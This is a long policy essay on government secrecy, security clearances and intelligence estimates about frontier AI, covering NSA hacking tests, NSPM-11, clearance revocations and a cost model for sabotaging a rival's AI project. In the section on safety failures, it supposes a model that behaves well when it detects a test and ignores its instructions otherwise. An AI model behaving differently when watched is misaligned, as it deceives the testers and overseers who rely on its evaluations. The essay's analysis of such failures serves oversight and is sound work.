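Secrecy seems easiest to justify when disclosure would do irreversible harm. A legislature can hold a missed hearing the next year, but nobody can take back a stolen model. Aschenbrenner also argues that a lead of one or two years would leave time to make very advanced AI safe, while a lead of one or two months would not. If he is right, a leak could reduce public safety more than any hearing would have improved it.

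This reasoning wrongly treats scrutiny as a minor democratic benefit with no bearing on safety. Bostrom points out that people can more easily fool themselves about whether a system is safe than about whether it is capable, because they get more feedback about capability. Outsiders are therefore most useful in judging safety, where insiders are most likely to be wrong. Secrecy also slows work down. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that security strong enough to stop a state would greatly slow safety research along with everything else.

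Officials who decide what to classify have little reason to consider how secrecy harms the public. An official may lose their career if something they left unclassified does harm, but will probably never hear about a harmless document they classified. This leads officials to overclassify, keeping information secret unnecessarily or for too long.

The best-known official study of the problem is the 1997 report of a commission that Congress set up under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan. Moynihan described secrecy as a form of government regulation, but one whose extent and content citizens cannot know. In 1995, officials created about 400,000 new secrets at the Top Secret level alone. By definition, releasing any Top Secret information could do exceptionally grave damage to the country, and it is hard to believe that all 400,000 secrets met that standard.

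The commission proposed a statute requiring officials to weigh the public benefit of disclosure, leave information unclassified if they had significant doubt about the need for secrecy, and normally let secrecy lapse after ten years. Congress never passed it. Executive Order 13526 includes the rule about doubt, but the official deciding whether to classify the information also judges whether there is significant doubt.

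Suppose an analyst writes ten pages on a Chinese AI company. Nine are based on papers the company has published online, and the tenth includes a paragraph from an intercepted email. The rules require her to mark each paragraph separately, but the document takes the highest marking. It goes into a safe, and a congressional aide without the right clearance never sees the other nine pages, even though no one has decided that they would tip off China.

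### Whether the secret will hold

The Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme to build the atomic bomb, is the usual example of a secret that held. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, the New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson describes how Congress approved $800 million for the project in 1944, when only seven or eight members knew about it. Officials hid the money under "expediting production" and asked congressional leaders to discourage questions. One of the members who knew told a reporter, but the Speaker of the House, Sam Rayburn, persuaded the reporter not to write about it. When Senator Harry Truman grew suspicious of the spending, the war secretary, Henry Stimson, asked him to trust the department. Truman learned the full story after he became president.

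Besides the handful of members who knew what the money was for, some others in Congress knew that the army was building something huge. The under secretary of war, Patterson (1945), wrote that he and his colleagues had mentioned the project "in a general way" to a House appropriations subcommittee in secret session, and that members had heard a good deal about it from their constituents.

Officials had not asked those few members for permission to begin. For the first years they used money that Congress had approved for other purposes, and they went to the leaders when they wanted more. The need to ask for money was a weak check even then. A set of hacking tests costs a tiny fraction of what an atomic bomb does, so the NSA may never need to make a funding request large enough to attract attention.

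Security officers on the Manhattan Project handled more than 1,500 cases of classified information reaching unauthorised people, according to FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). Most seem to have been accidental. In 1943, officers traced several alarming sermons about uranium 235 to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. They also handled about 100 suspected espionage cases. The project's historians, writing in 1944, believed that prompt action had stopped any substantial loss, but they were mistaken, as Aftergood (2014) points out in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union details of the bomb's design before its first test, and Soviet intelligence knew far more about the project than most of Congress did.

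So an inspector should ask who a secret can be kept from, and for how long. Aschenbrenner thinks AI companies could keep their most important methods secret, because only a few dozen people need the details of any one method, and trading firms already protect secrets that an employee could reveal in an hour's conversation. But he also describes how an engineer took AI code from Google by pasting it into a notes app and converting the notes to PDF, and he quotes the investor Marc Andreessen's assumption that China gets nightly downloads of everything the American labs do.

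Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024, and some companies have presumably improved their security since. In *Security*, a talk that the research group FAR.AI published, a co-leader of an industry task force said the task force aimed to give American laboratories the option of the highest security level within three years. Government agencies lose secrets too. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools widely attributed to the NSA, and the WannaCry attack used one of them to spread. Classifying a secret that a rival already has mainly keeps it from the people who would have checked it.

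### Whether something narrower would do

A partial disclosure can reveal more than intended. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why states seldom agree to limit weapons. An agreement has to let each side see enough to catch cheating, but not so much that it learns how to attack. Often no level of openness meets both conditions. In the 1990s Saddam Hussein obstructed weapons inspectors in Iraq partly because the office that hid his weapons programmes also ran his bodyguard. Letting inspectors into that office would have helped the Americans, who were trying to have him overthrown. The same problem could arise in an AI laboratory, where foreign inspectors could learn the laboratory's methods while checking a single training run.

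The paper also describes a case where the trade-off looked hopeless until negotiators worked out exactly what inspectors needed to know. Early in the 1980s talks on medium-range missiles, the United States demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. The eventual treaty allowed far less. At one factory, American negotiators proposed a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. They accepted that the Soviets might hide a few violations.

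Domestic oversight should usually be easier than inspection by a rival state. A cleared inspector who reads the NSA's test results might leak them, but unlike a rival state, she has no military that could use them. An official who argues that only complete secrecy will do therefore has to explain why even she can't see the results, which is much harder than explaining why they can't be published.

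The Smyth Report is a precedent for narrower disclosure to the public. On 12 August 1945, six days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the army released a book-length account of the bomb project by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had his scientific adviser Richard Tolman draw up rules for what the book could contain. The criteria included whether competent scientists already knew a fact or could work it out, and whether a small group in a college laboratory could discover it within a year. The book described the physics and the main ways of making bomb material, but left out the design of the implosion bomb, in which explosives crush a ball of plutonium.

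Tolman's test is a good one for AI. If a competent university group could reproduce a result within a year, classifying it delays a well-funded rival by at most a year.

The Smyth Report was also a means of control. In his preface, Groves warned that anyone who disclosed more without permission risked severe penalties. In *Smyth's Report Drew Secrecy Lines and Was Not Misinformation*, von Hippel defends the book as an honest statement of what the government could release. It could be both. Wellerstein writes that officials released some information to reinforce the secrecy of the rest. An agency that publishes a summary of an AI test also chooses what to include, so readers need someone with access to the full version to confirm that the summary is fair.

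### A hacking benchmark

There are good reasons to classify at least the questions in the NSA's hacking tests. Hickok, a critic of the arrangement, accepts in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) that secrecy stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and can't detect. A test might also use an unrepaired software flaw, which publication would reveal. And published questions soon end up in companies' training data, so a high score may show only that a model has seen the answers.

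She objects mostly to the secrecy of everything else. The order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Outsiders cannot learn whether the NSA applies its threshold consistently. The law firm Ropes & Gray adds that developers may not know in advance whether their models will cross the threshold, and that the public cannot comment on the criteria, though it usually can comment on federal standards. Officials can even withhold a model's result from its developer.

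An exam board faces a milder version of this problem. It keeps next year's questions secret but publishes the syllabus and pass mark, tells candidates their grades and hears appeals. The NSA could likewise publish the kinds of skill it tests, a plain description of the threshold and the number of models it has designated.

The best argument against publishing the threshold is that a developer might train its model to score just below it. That would be hard to do precisely without seeing the questions, and if the model really became worse at hacking, the government would have what it wants. A foreign company would learn what level of ability worries U.S. officials, which is useful, but it can already test its own models. In a few cases the description might reveal a weakness, for example by naming a kind of network that the NSA thinks models can now break into, and officials could leave that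 out.

Hiding a test result from the model's own developer is the hardest kind of secrecy to defend, because the developer already has the model, which a spy would want far more than its score.

### The date a rival will reach a threshold

Suppose American intelligence agencies estimate that a Chinese company will have a model that can do most of its own AI research by March 2028. Publishing the estimate would tell China's government little about its own company, but it might reveal how the Americans know, which could be fatal for an engineer who has been passing on test results. A more precise estimate is more dangerous, because "March 2028, after a failed training run last autumn" points to somebody who knew about the run.

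A rounded version, such as "probably between 2027 and 2030", reveals much less, and private forecasters publish their own guesses anyway. It would still show China how worried the Americans are. Beijing might hurry in response, or be reassured if the date is later than Chinese officials feared. Because the effect is hard to predict, an official who cites it should explain why China would react one way rather than the other.

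Keeping such an estimate from everyone is dangerous, because the government may use it to justify racing ahead, loosening safety rules or attacking the company. Fear of a German bomb helped drive the Manhattan Project. According to the Department of Energy (2010), the fear lasted until an Allied mission investigated in 1944, although Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. Publishing the wartime estimates would not have corrected them, since the missing evidence was in Germany. But a second group of cleared analysts can look for a mistake of that size without alerting the rival, and the government can at least publish the estimate's range. When to release more is a separate question, because the government may be trying to influence the rival as well as inform its own citizens.

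### A sabotage plan

The tipping-off argument is about as strong as it can be for an actual plan to damage a rival's data centre. The target does not know the time or method, and could immediately use either to protect itself. If it set a trap, people might die. Few officials need the details, which have to stay secret only until the operation is over. Redaction would be pointless, since little of the plan would be left without the target, date and method.

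The risk of tipping off rivals doesn't justify keeping everything about a sabotage plan secret. A government can say publicly whether it considers itself entitled to sabotage foreign AI projects, who would have to approve it and which targets it rules out, such as hospitals that share a power supply with a data centre. If it hopes to deter rivals, it has to tell them about the threat. Officials can also brief a few legislators in a secure room without alerting the rival, though this doesn't guarantee adequate oversight. Edmondson found that one of the senators told about the atomic bomb in 1944 had never heard of fission, so he can't have been well placed to question the project.

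The secrecy should also expire. Once the government has finished or abandoned an operation, the remaining reasons for secrecy are narrower, such as protecting an agent or a technique it might use again.

### A safety failure in one's own model

Suppose that government testers find that an American model behaves well whenever it detects a test and ignores its instructions otherwise. Classifying the finding would keep a rival from learning that its own models might do the same. But an uncontrolled Chinese model could harm Americans too, so helping the rival would mostly benefit the United States. Bostrom's conclusion about safety techniques applies almost directly.

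Keeping a model's fault secret would most harm the customers who rely on the model and other American developers, who might be training models with the same fault. It would most benefit whoever built or approved the model. Executive Order 13526 forbids officials to classify information in order to hide a mistake or prevent embarrassment, but it allows them to classify an embarrassing mistake for other reasons, which they can usually find.

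Publishing a safety failure can sometimes do harm. A detailed recipe for making the model misbehave would help attackers until the developer fixes it, and if soldiers rely on the model, news of the fault could help an enemy exploit it. Delaying publication usually solves both problems. Security researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software commonly tell the maker first, allow a fixed period for repairs, often 90 days, and then publish. An agency could do the same with a safety failure by announcing at once that it had found a serious fault in a named model and publishing the recipe later. If the fault is in a weapon, the agency might have to withhold the model's name too, in which case an inspector should be able to see the name and the date when the agency will reconsider the secrecy.

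## Choosing who may take part: security clearances

Once officials classify a hacking test or an estimate of a rival's progress, only people with the right clearance can examine it, so the clearance system largely determines who is in a position to disagree. The system is designed to keep out spies and people they could exploit, not to bring together a range of opinion, and it does the latter badly for frontier AI.

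### How someone gets a clearance

A federal agency or an approved contractor has to sponsor anyone who applies for a clearance, as USFCR's *Security Clearance Levels Explained* notes. The applicant then fills in a long questionnaire about relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests, and investigators check the answers. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does about 95 per cent of the government's background investigations, according to GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors.

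At the next stage, adjudication, an official weighs the results against thirteen guidelines on matters such as foreign influence, money problems and drinking. If the official approves, the applicant becomes eligible to see classified information up to a certain level, and automated checks continue afterwards.

Eligibility alone doesn't give anyone access to classified information, because agencies decide need-to-know separately for each compartment. That decision is the hardest to contest. An applicant who fails adjudication can normally get written reasons, as far as secrecy allows, and appeal within the government. Someone denied access to a compartment usually has no appeal, because the agency hasn't accused them of anything, only decided that they don't need the information.

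The DNI sets the government-wide rules for security clearance investigations and adjudications. Clayton therefore oversees the system that determines who can check the intelligence agencies' work on AI, including his own.

Members of Congress need no clearance because they hold elected office. Their staff do need one, and each member has only a few cleared aides. A senator might be able to read the NSA's test results in a secure room, but she couldn't bring the computer scientist on her staff unless he had a clearance and the agency had admitted him. She also couldn't discuss what she had read with a professor. Most legislators are not AI specialists, and these rules often keep out the experts who could help them decide what to ask.

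### Numbers and waiting times

About 5.5 million people were eligible for classified information in early fiscal 2026, according to Defense Department data reported by ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers. Only 2.2 to 2.4 million had access, meaning they held a job that required it. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* states that the figures include people who have left but remain eligible, and omit four intelligence agencies, including the NSA.

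For contractors' employees, an initial Top Secret clearance took 243 days on average, according to figures DCSA gave an advisory committee in 2026. ClearanceJobs breaks this down into 20 days to start the case, 97 for the investigation and 126 for adjudication. A Secret clearance took 197 days. Officials sometimes quote much shorter times. The Performance Accountability Council's *FY26 Q2 Personnel Vetting QPR* gave 57 days for Top Secret cases, but that covered only the investigation stage of the fastest 90 per cent of cases. GAO found that 86 per cent of the timing statistics it analysed were inaccurate, and concluded that much of what agencies told Congress and the public between 2020 and 2024 understated the wait.

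Within the Defense Department, approving a cleared worker's move to a new organisation takes only about two days. A large contractor can therefore put a cleared engineer on an AI project within days, while a start-up might pay an uncleared new employee for eight months before they can see classified material. The start-up itself also needs a sponsor, which is hard to find without existing classified work.

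### Who drops out of the debate about AI

Under a 1995 executive order, only US citizens can hold a clearance. An agency can give a foreign expert limited access for a particular project, but only to information the government would release to the expert's country. This exception doesn't help a Chinese citizen with inside knowledge of Chinese AI companies.

The rule excludes more talent in AI than in most fields. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University research centre, that roughly 70 per cent of leading US-based AI researchers in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. The share who are foreign nationals is lower, because many have become citizens and some are Americans who studied abroad. The companies don't publish figures. Naturalised citizens can get clearances, but parents in Shanghai,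 for example, count as a possible source of pressure, and the investigation may take longer.

Academics often have no sponsor for a clearance. Those who find one must sign a lifelong secrecy agreement and, for the most sensitive material, let the government review related writing before publication, which is a heavy demand on people whose careers depend on publishing. An agency's critics can see its classified material only if the agency decides they need to know it.

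An invented example shows how these filters combine. A congressional committee asks an intelligence agency to convene twelve experts, who have a year to estimate the chance that a certain Chinese company will have a model able to do most of its own AI research by the end of 2028. The agency sponsors only those whose employers already do classified work. Before anyone has seen secret evidence, the estimates range from 15 to 90 per cent and average 52.

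| Stage | Who drops out, and their estimate | Experts left | Range left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | A Chinese researcher who used to work at the company (15%) and an Indian chip designer (40%) | 10 | 20–90% |
| Sponsorship | The founder of a small firm that tests Chinese models (90%) and a professor whose university does no classified work (30%) | 8 | 20–85% |
| Application | A professor who won't let officials review her writing (85%) | 7 | 20–85% |
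| Investigation and adjudication | A Chinese-born American with parents in Shanghai, whose case is still open after a year (85%) | 6 | 20–60% |
| Need-to-know | A cleared former official who has attacked the administration's AI policy in public (20%) | 5 | 45–60% |

The remaining five are three engineers from large defence contractors, a scientist from a government weapons laboratory and a retired intelligence analyst. Their average is still 52 per cent, but the procedure has removed most of the disagreement. A committee that reads "45 to 60 per cent" will think the estimate much firmer than the original twelve did.

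The example assumes that people who do classified work think fairly alike. Some clustering of views seems likely because they share employers, training and briefings, but a real panel might keep a wider range. Its views might also drift in one direction, since contractors sell to a government that worries about China. The five will also see secret evidence, which could be more useful than seven outside opinions. But if that evidence includes a leaked test score, the Chinese researcher, who left at the first stage, is the person best placed to say whether the company runs its tests that way.

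### What vetting protects against

Espionage against AI companies is a real danger. Even Jason Ross Arnold, who has written extensively about the harms of excessive government secrecy, wants much stricter protection for AI laboratories. Arnold (2025) argues in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that Chinese intelligence services are very likely targeting the laboratories, and that transparency rules alone can't stop theft or sabotage.

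A recent case gives the worry some support. On 9 October 2026 federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI. Prosecutors allege that he hid a recording device behind a television in a conference room at the company's San Francisco offices. The National's *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* (2026) quotes his lawyer, who stresses that the charge is illegal recording, not theft of trade secrets or work for a foreign government. ABP Live's *Saudi National Arrested For Planting Recording Device At OpenAI San Francisco Office* reports that OpenAI found no evidence that he had improperly accessed or extracted its models' files, source code or customer data. Clayton cited the case as evidence of "the lengths that people will go to" but did not call it state-sponsored, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’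 Of The AI Race*.

Vetting misses spies too. Klaus Fuchs, who spied for the Soviet Union inside the Manhattan Project, had passed British security checks. Vetting also catches the wrong people, and some academics fear a repeat of the China Initiative. According to Marine Corps Times, the first Trump administration charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists with fraud under that initiative, then dropped nearly all the charges.

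The case for strict vetting is strong for anyone who would learn a spy's name or could copy a model's files, but weaker for someone who would see only a summary of the evidence and the analysts' conclusion.

Trump's NSPM-11 would extend government vetting into the companies. Section 4(c) told the Defense and Energy Departments, the DNI and the NSA to develop partnerships with willing AI companies by 3 October 2026, and it lists "assisting with personnel vetting" as one kind of help. Just Security's article welcomes this as an alternative to excluding foreigners outright. Officials had considered such an exclusion before industry objected, and the June order against Anthropic briefly imposed one. The article recommends light checks for most employees and rigorous ones for the few who could move a model's files or disable its safeguards.

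The proposal has a drawback for employees. California law entitles job candidates to know about certain outside background reports and to request copies. Just Security suggests that the government could keep sensitive counterintelligence information to itself and send the company only a recommendation. An engineer might then lose access to her project without her or her employer learning why. NSPM-11 gives her no appeal, and because the recommendation would be advice to a private company, she might not even have the appeal available to someone denied a clearance.

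### Revocation as a sanction

In 1983 the Navy refused a clearance to Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine base, because of his criminal record and a past drinking problem. He couldn't do the job without one, so the Navy dismissed him. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board hearing federal employees' appeals could not review the substance of the Navy's decision. The justices reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that predicting whether a person will betray secrets should be left to the agencies responsible for them. But they said courts were reluctant to intrude "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", which leaves Congress room to allow such a review.

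Egan's case concerned one man's personal history. In 2025 Trump used the same power against groups of people who had opposed him. On his first day back in office he revoked the clearances of about fifty former intelligence officials, most of whom had signed a letter in 2020 suggesting that Russia might be behind a story about Joe Biden's son. In March he revoked access to classified information for Biden, Kamala Harris and others. In April he revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA who had vouched for the security of the 2020 election, and suspended the clearances of people at SentinelOne, the cybersecurity company where Krebs worked.

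Trump also issued orders that suspended clearances at several large law firms that had hired his adversaries or taken cases he disliked, and cut the firms off from federal contracts and buildings. Some firms gave in before any court could rule. Paul Weiss pledged $40 million in free legal work for causes the administration backed, and Trump withdrew his order against it, according to CBS News' *DOJ asks appeals court to restore Trump's executive orders targeting law firms*.

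Four other firms sued, and four district judges struck down the orders against them. Another judge ordered the government to restore the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers. The government said in January 2026 that it would comply while it appealed, according to Law360's *Mark Zaid v. Executive Office of the President, et al*.

The appeals depend on how broadly *Egan* applies. The firms' lawyer, Paul Clement, contrasted individual vetting with blanket punishment. The Texas Lawbook quotes his example of a Perkins Coie lawyer who received a clearance in February 2025 after an exhaustive individual process and lost it within weeks, along with everybody else at the firm. On this view, a court can strike down a blanket suspension without second-guessing any judgment about a particular person.

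At the appeal hearing in May 2026, the government's lawyer, Abhishek Kambli, argued that courts cannot review a clearance revocation, whatever the reason for it, even race or religion (Foretek, 2026, *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*). Judge Cornelia Pillard asked about a future Democratic president who revoked the clearance of every lawyer representing a Republican. Kambli agreed that no court could intervene, and named impeachment, elections and new legislation as the remedies, according to Law&Crime's *Trump DOJ stuns opponent with defense of law firm executive orders*. Clearances looked like the government's best chance of a partial win. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* reports that Judge Neomi Rao questioned whether precedent let the court resolve that dispute at all.

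An AI company could face the same sanction. If a president suspended the clearances of everyone at a developer, the company could lose its classified contracts and would have no employee able to examine the NSA's case against its models. The threat could also silence outside experts who need a clearance to earn their living, and unlike the firms, a consultant probably can't afford a lawsuit. Officials can use clearances against whistleblowers in the same way.

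### Letting more outsiders in

JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who have advised the US government on classified questions since about 1960, is a good precedent for cleared outside panels. Its members choose their own successors, which makes it harder for an agency to fill the group with friends. In the 1960s several members studied whether nuclear weapons would help in Vietnam and concluded that using them would be a mistake. But the government pays for the group's studies, and when the Pentagon ended its contract in 2019, JASON survived only because another agency stepped in. A panel reviewing intelligence agencies' AI estimates would need a budget those agencies couldn't cut, perhaps from Congress.

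The White House has described the members of NSPM-11's planned "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" as top experts from outside government, and Trump gave the federal personnel office until 3 October 2026 to begin setting up the reserve. A law firm wrote on Mondaq that the memorandum doesn't explain how this will work. The reserve's purpose is to "provide support" to federal efforts as needed, so its members would be extra staff. The memorandum gives them neither clearances nor the job of questioning conclusions.

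A committee could also insist that a cleared panel include known critics. Finding candidates shouldn't be hard, because more than three million people in the Defense Department's data are eligible but have no current access. They mainly need a need-to-know decision, which the agency could make in an afternoon. Many are former soldiers and officials, so the panel would gain different opinions more easily than different backgrounds. A critic who reads the evidence and still disagrees can't tell the public why, and officials can cite her participation as proof that the process was fair. She should at least have the right to send a classified dissent directly to the congressional committee.

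An unclassified parallel review avoids the clearance problem. In the example, the seven excluded experts would answer the same question from public evidence, and the committee would receive both reports. If the outsiders said 15 to 90 per cent and the cleared panel said 45 to 60, a cleared reader could ask which secret evidence justified the narrower range. If nobody could name any, the range was probably narrower because of who was on the panel. The review would cost little and reveal almost nothing to the rival, since its sources are public. It would work best for companies that release their models and worst for a secret military project, where the outsiders would mostly be guessing. Even then, the committee would learn how much of the official estimate rested on evidence that only the agency's chosen five had seen.

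## Judging how far a rival's AI has got, and keeping the judgment honest

An estimate of a foreign company's progress matters most when a government is considering attacking the company. Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), the proposal that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage any bid for AI dominance, works only if states can tell such a bid from ordinary research. Suppose the president asks, as the imaginary panel was asked, how likely it is that a certain Chinese company will have a model able to do most of its own AI research by the end of 2028. Below, "close" means that the company will have such a model by then.

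### How an estimate is made

Someone first has to request the estimate, or at least rank its subject, which agencies call tasking. The DNI keeps the list of priorities that guides collection. In section 4(e) of NSPM-11, the White House told the DNI to give priority to foreign AI across the "AI technology stack", which the memorandum defines as running from chips, data centres and cloud services to training data, models, their security and their applications. The order also covers how foreigners use AI, and foreign AI "governance and policies" that threaten American national security, economic security or "strategic competitiveness".

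That wording is loose enough to include a European law that makes American companies lose customers. The order sets no deadline, although most tasks in the memorandum are due within 90 or 120 days, and it doesn't require any particular estimate. Because it stresses threats, an officer following it would certainly report that the Chinese company had bought more chips. She would have less reason to report that the company had delayed a model because its engineers thought it unsafe, though the president should want to know both.

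Customs records, smuggling cases and intercepted orders help analysts count an AI company's chips. Satellite pictures of substations and cooling equipment help them estimate its power capacity. Job adverts, papers and the movements of well-known engineers suggest what the company is working on. To learn about an unreleased model, intelligence agencies need a source inside the company or access to its computers.

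Suppose the pictures suggest that the company's biggest data centre draws 100 megawatts. An Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, so the building could power about 70,000 of them. Running together for 100 days at 40 per cent of top speed, they would perform about 2.4 × 10²⁶ calculations, roughly ten times the usual outside estimate for training GPT-4. But if two thirds of the chips are serving customers, the figure drops to 8 × 10²⁵. Less efficient Chinese chips would lower it again, while better training methods would let the company do more with fewer calculations. The analysts could easily be wrong by a factor of five, and they would still have to judge whether the resulting model could do research, which is harder.

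For the most formal kind of estimate, an officer of the National Intelligence Council (NIC), a group of senior analysts who work for the DNI, settles the exact question with the agencies and arranges a draft. The question must be exact because "most of its own AI research" could mean that the model writes most of the code or that it chooses the experiments, and models could reach those two stages years apart. The other agencies then review the draft line by line, a process called coordination. An agency that still disagrees can record its dissent in the text or a footnote, and the agency heads approve the estimate. A briefer then presents the result to the president, often as a short item in the daily brief, which may leave out the footnote.

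Coordination has recently become patchier. In a Reuters report carried by Drudge Retort as *US Intelligence Sharing Has Fractured Under Trump* (2026), two US officials said the CIA stopped co-writing assessments with the NIC in 2025. Another official said the CIA had resumed co-writing some of them in recent months, and its spokeswoman said it "participates fully". If the CIA stayed out of the AI estimate, the president might receive CIA and NIC papers that disagree, and nobody would have had to explain why.

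The public gets much less. According to Dawn, the agencies wrote in their 2025 Annual Threat Assessment that China sought to displace the United States as the top AI power by 2030. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) reports that a year later they called AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and China "the most capable competitor". These statements describe ambition and rank, and China had itself announced much the same ambition in 2017. Neither assessment gives a probability or the number of months between the best Chinese and American models, which someone deciding about sabotage would need.

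### How one word can change the decision

In *Analytic Standards* (Intelligence Community Directive 203, 2015), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) defined seven terms for probability, each with a percentage range. Analysts who state a probability must use these terms or a matching set of synonyms, such as "probable" for "likely".

The choice of term can settle whether sabotage looks worthwhile. Suppose that doing nothing costs 100 if the company is close and nothing if it isn't. Sabotage costs 40 either way, in retaliation, money and lost trust, and it works 80 per cent of the time. The units are arbitrary. If *p* is the chance that the company is close, then:

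- waiting costs 100*p* on average
- sabotage costs 40 + 20*p* on average, because one attempt in five fails and the harm then happens anyway

Sabotage is cheaper when 100*p* is greater than 40 + 20*p*, which means when *p* is above 0.5.

| Term in Directive 203 | Chance | Average cost of waiting | Average cost of sabotage | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | 1–5 | 40–41 | Wait |
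| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 5–20 | 41–44 | Wait |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 20–45 | 44–49 | Wait |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | 45–55 | 49–51 | Depends |
| Likely | 55–80% | 55–80 | 51–56 | Sabotage |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 80–95 | 56–59 | Sabotage |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | 95–99 | 59–60 | Sabotage |

Moving the estimate from "unlikely" to "likely" therefore reverses the decision, and an honest analyst might need to shift by only a dozen percentage points to do it. Errors in either direction do equal harm here. If the true chance is 30 per cent and the analysts write "likely", the president orders sabotage, with an expected loss of 46 instead of the 30 from waiting. If the true chance is 70 per cent and they write "unlikely", he waits, with an expected loss of 70 instead of the 54 from sabotage.

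The threshold probability is the cost of sabotage divided by the harm times the chance that sabotage works, so 40 ÷ (100 × 0.8), or 50 per cent. If sabotage works only 60 per cent of the time, the threshold rises to 67 per cent, and at 40 per cent or less sabotage is never worthwhile. If the harm is 200 instead of 100, the threshold falls to 25 per cent, and even "unlikely" can justify an attack. A president who wants to act can therefore make the case by arguing that the harm would be greater, without changing the estimate of the rival's progress. The success rate will probably come from the agency that would carry out the operation, which has reasons to be optimistic. An inspector should ask where each number came from, even if nobody wrote the numbers down.

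The president could also try to find out more before deciding. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the company is close, waiting and sabotage both have an expected loss of 50. If he could learn the truth first, he would attack only if the company was close, losing 60, and would otherwise lose nothing, for an average loss of 30. Learning the truth would therefore be worth up to 20, as long as he learned it in time.

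Directive 203 separates probability from confidence, which describes the quality of the evidence. Analysts may not put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, so that nobody mistakes "high confidence" for "very likely". A judgment of "likely" made with low confidence is a reason to investigate further before doing anything irreversible.

Analysts could also decline to judge. In March 2026, senators asked Tulsi Gabbard, then the DNI, whether Iran had posed an imminent threat before the United States attacked it. She replied that this was for the president to determine, according to The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Stops Judging, It Stops Mattering* (2026). The column objects that assessing capability, intent and timing is the analysts' job. If analysts treated the question of whether a company is "close" the same way, they would list its chips and test scores and leave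 the conclusion to the people who wanted the operation.

### The safeguards, and what has changed

Congress wrote the main safeguards into the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, after the September 11 attacks and the false judgment that Iraq had chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Barry Zulauf, the intelligence community's analytic ombudsman from 2018 to 2021, describes three sections of the act in *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis* (2021). Section 1017 calls for alternative analysis, section 1019 requires analysis to be independent of political considerations, and section 1020 gives analysts somebody to complain to.

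Directive 203 turns these duties into working rules, several of which an inspector could check against a single document. Analysts have to describe how good their sources are, including a source's possible motives. They have to state any assumption the judgment depends on, and what follows if it is wrong. They should consider plausible alternatives, tell readers about significant disagreements between agencies, and explain any change from earlier judgments, such as what new information or reasoning moved an estimate from "unlikely" in March to "likely" in June.

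The rules have critics on two sides. Julia Curlee, a former CIA analyst, and Michael Feinberg, a former FBI official, think the rules improved analysis only modestly, mostly by making agencies' papers easier to compare (*Gradually, and Then Suddenly*, 2026). A proposal in The Cipher Brief would put usefulness to decision-makers first among the directive's nine standards of craft, rather than fifth. Late or irrelevant analysis is worthless, but the closer analysts work to the people planning an operation, the harder it becomes to tell them that the operation has no basis.

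The ombudsman can advise analysts, arbitrate, recommend changes and open inquiries, but cannot rewrite an estimate or punish anyone. Analysts outside ODNI normally have to try their own agency's procedures first, though they can skip them if they fear exposure. In late 2020, analysts complained about the handling of intelligence on Russian and Chinese interference in the US election. By the account of Zulauf, the ombudsman at the time, almost all of those he interviewed had already gone to their managers without result. He and his deputy concluded that officials up to the top of ODNI had broken the law and the directive, and they told the DNI, John Ratcliffe, in person. Zulauf carried a signed resignation letter in case Ratcliffe tried to fire him.

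Ratcliffe let the report go to the Senate unchanged. The case is impressive, though Zulauf is describing his own conduct, and the outcome depended on a few people's courage. The report is dated 6 January 2021, two months after the election, and a mistaken estimate of a rival's AI that led to sabotage would need correcting faster.

The written rules appear not to have changed since 2025. In August 2026, the intelligence community's page *IC Analytic Standards* listed June 2023 as the last time a DNI revised and approved them. A FAS list of directives marks 2025 amendments to others but none to Directive 203. This is weak evidence, because the list omits a technical amendment that ODNI made to Directive 203 in December 2022.

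The people who apply the rules have changed a great deal. In August 2025, Gabbard announced that she would shrink ODNI by more than 40 per cent, which ODNI (2025) presented as cutting "bloat". Bill Pulte, who became acting DNI in June 2026 after she resigned, went further. A source in CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies* (2026) said that the people who left had no tasks or outdated ones. Curlee and Feinberg write that Pulte removed at least 21 career staff from the NIC, nearly emptying it, and fired the head of mission integration. *Director of National Intelligence office cuts reach key coordination function* (DiMolfetta, 2026) instead reports that a senior official was placed on leave.

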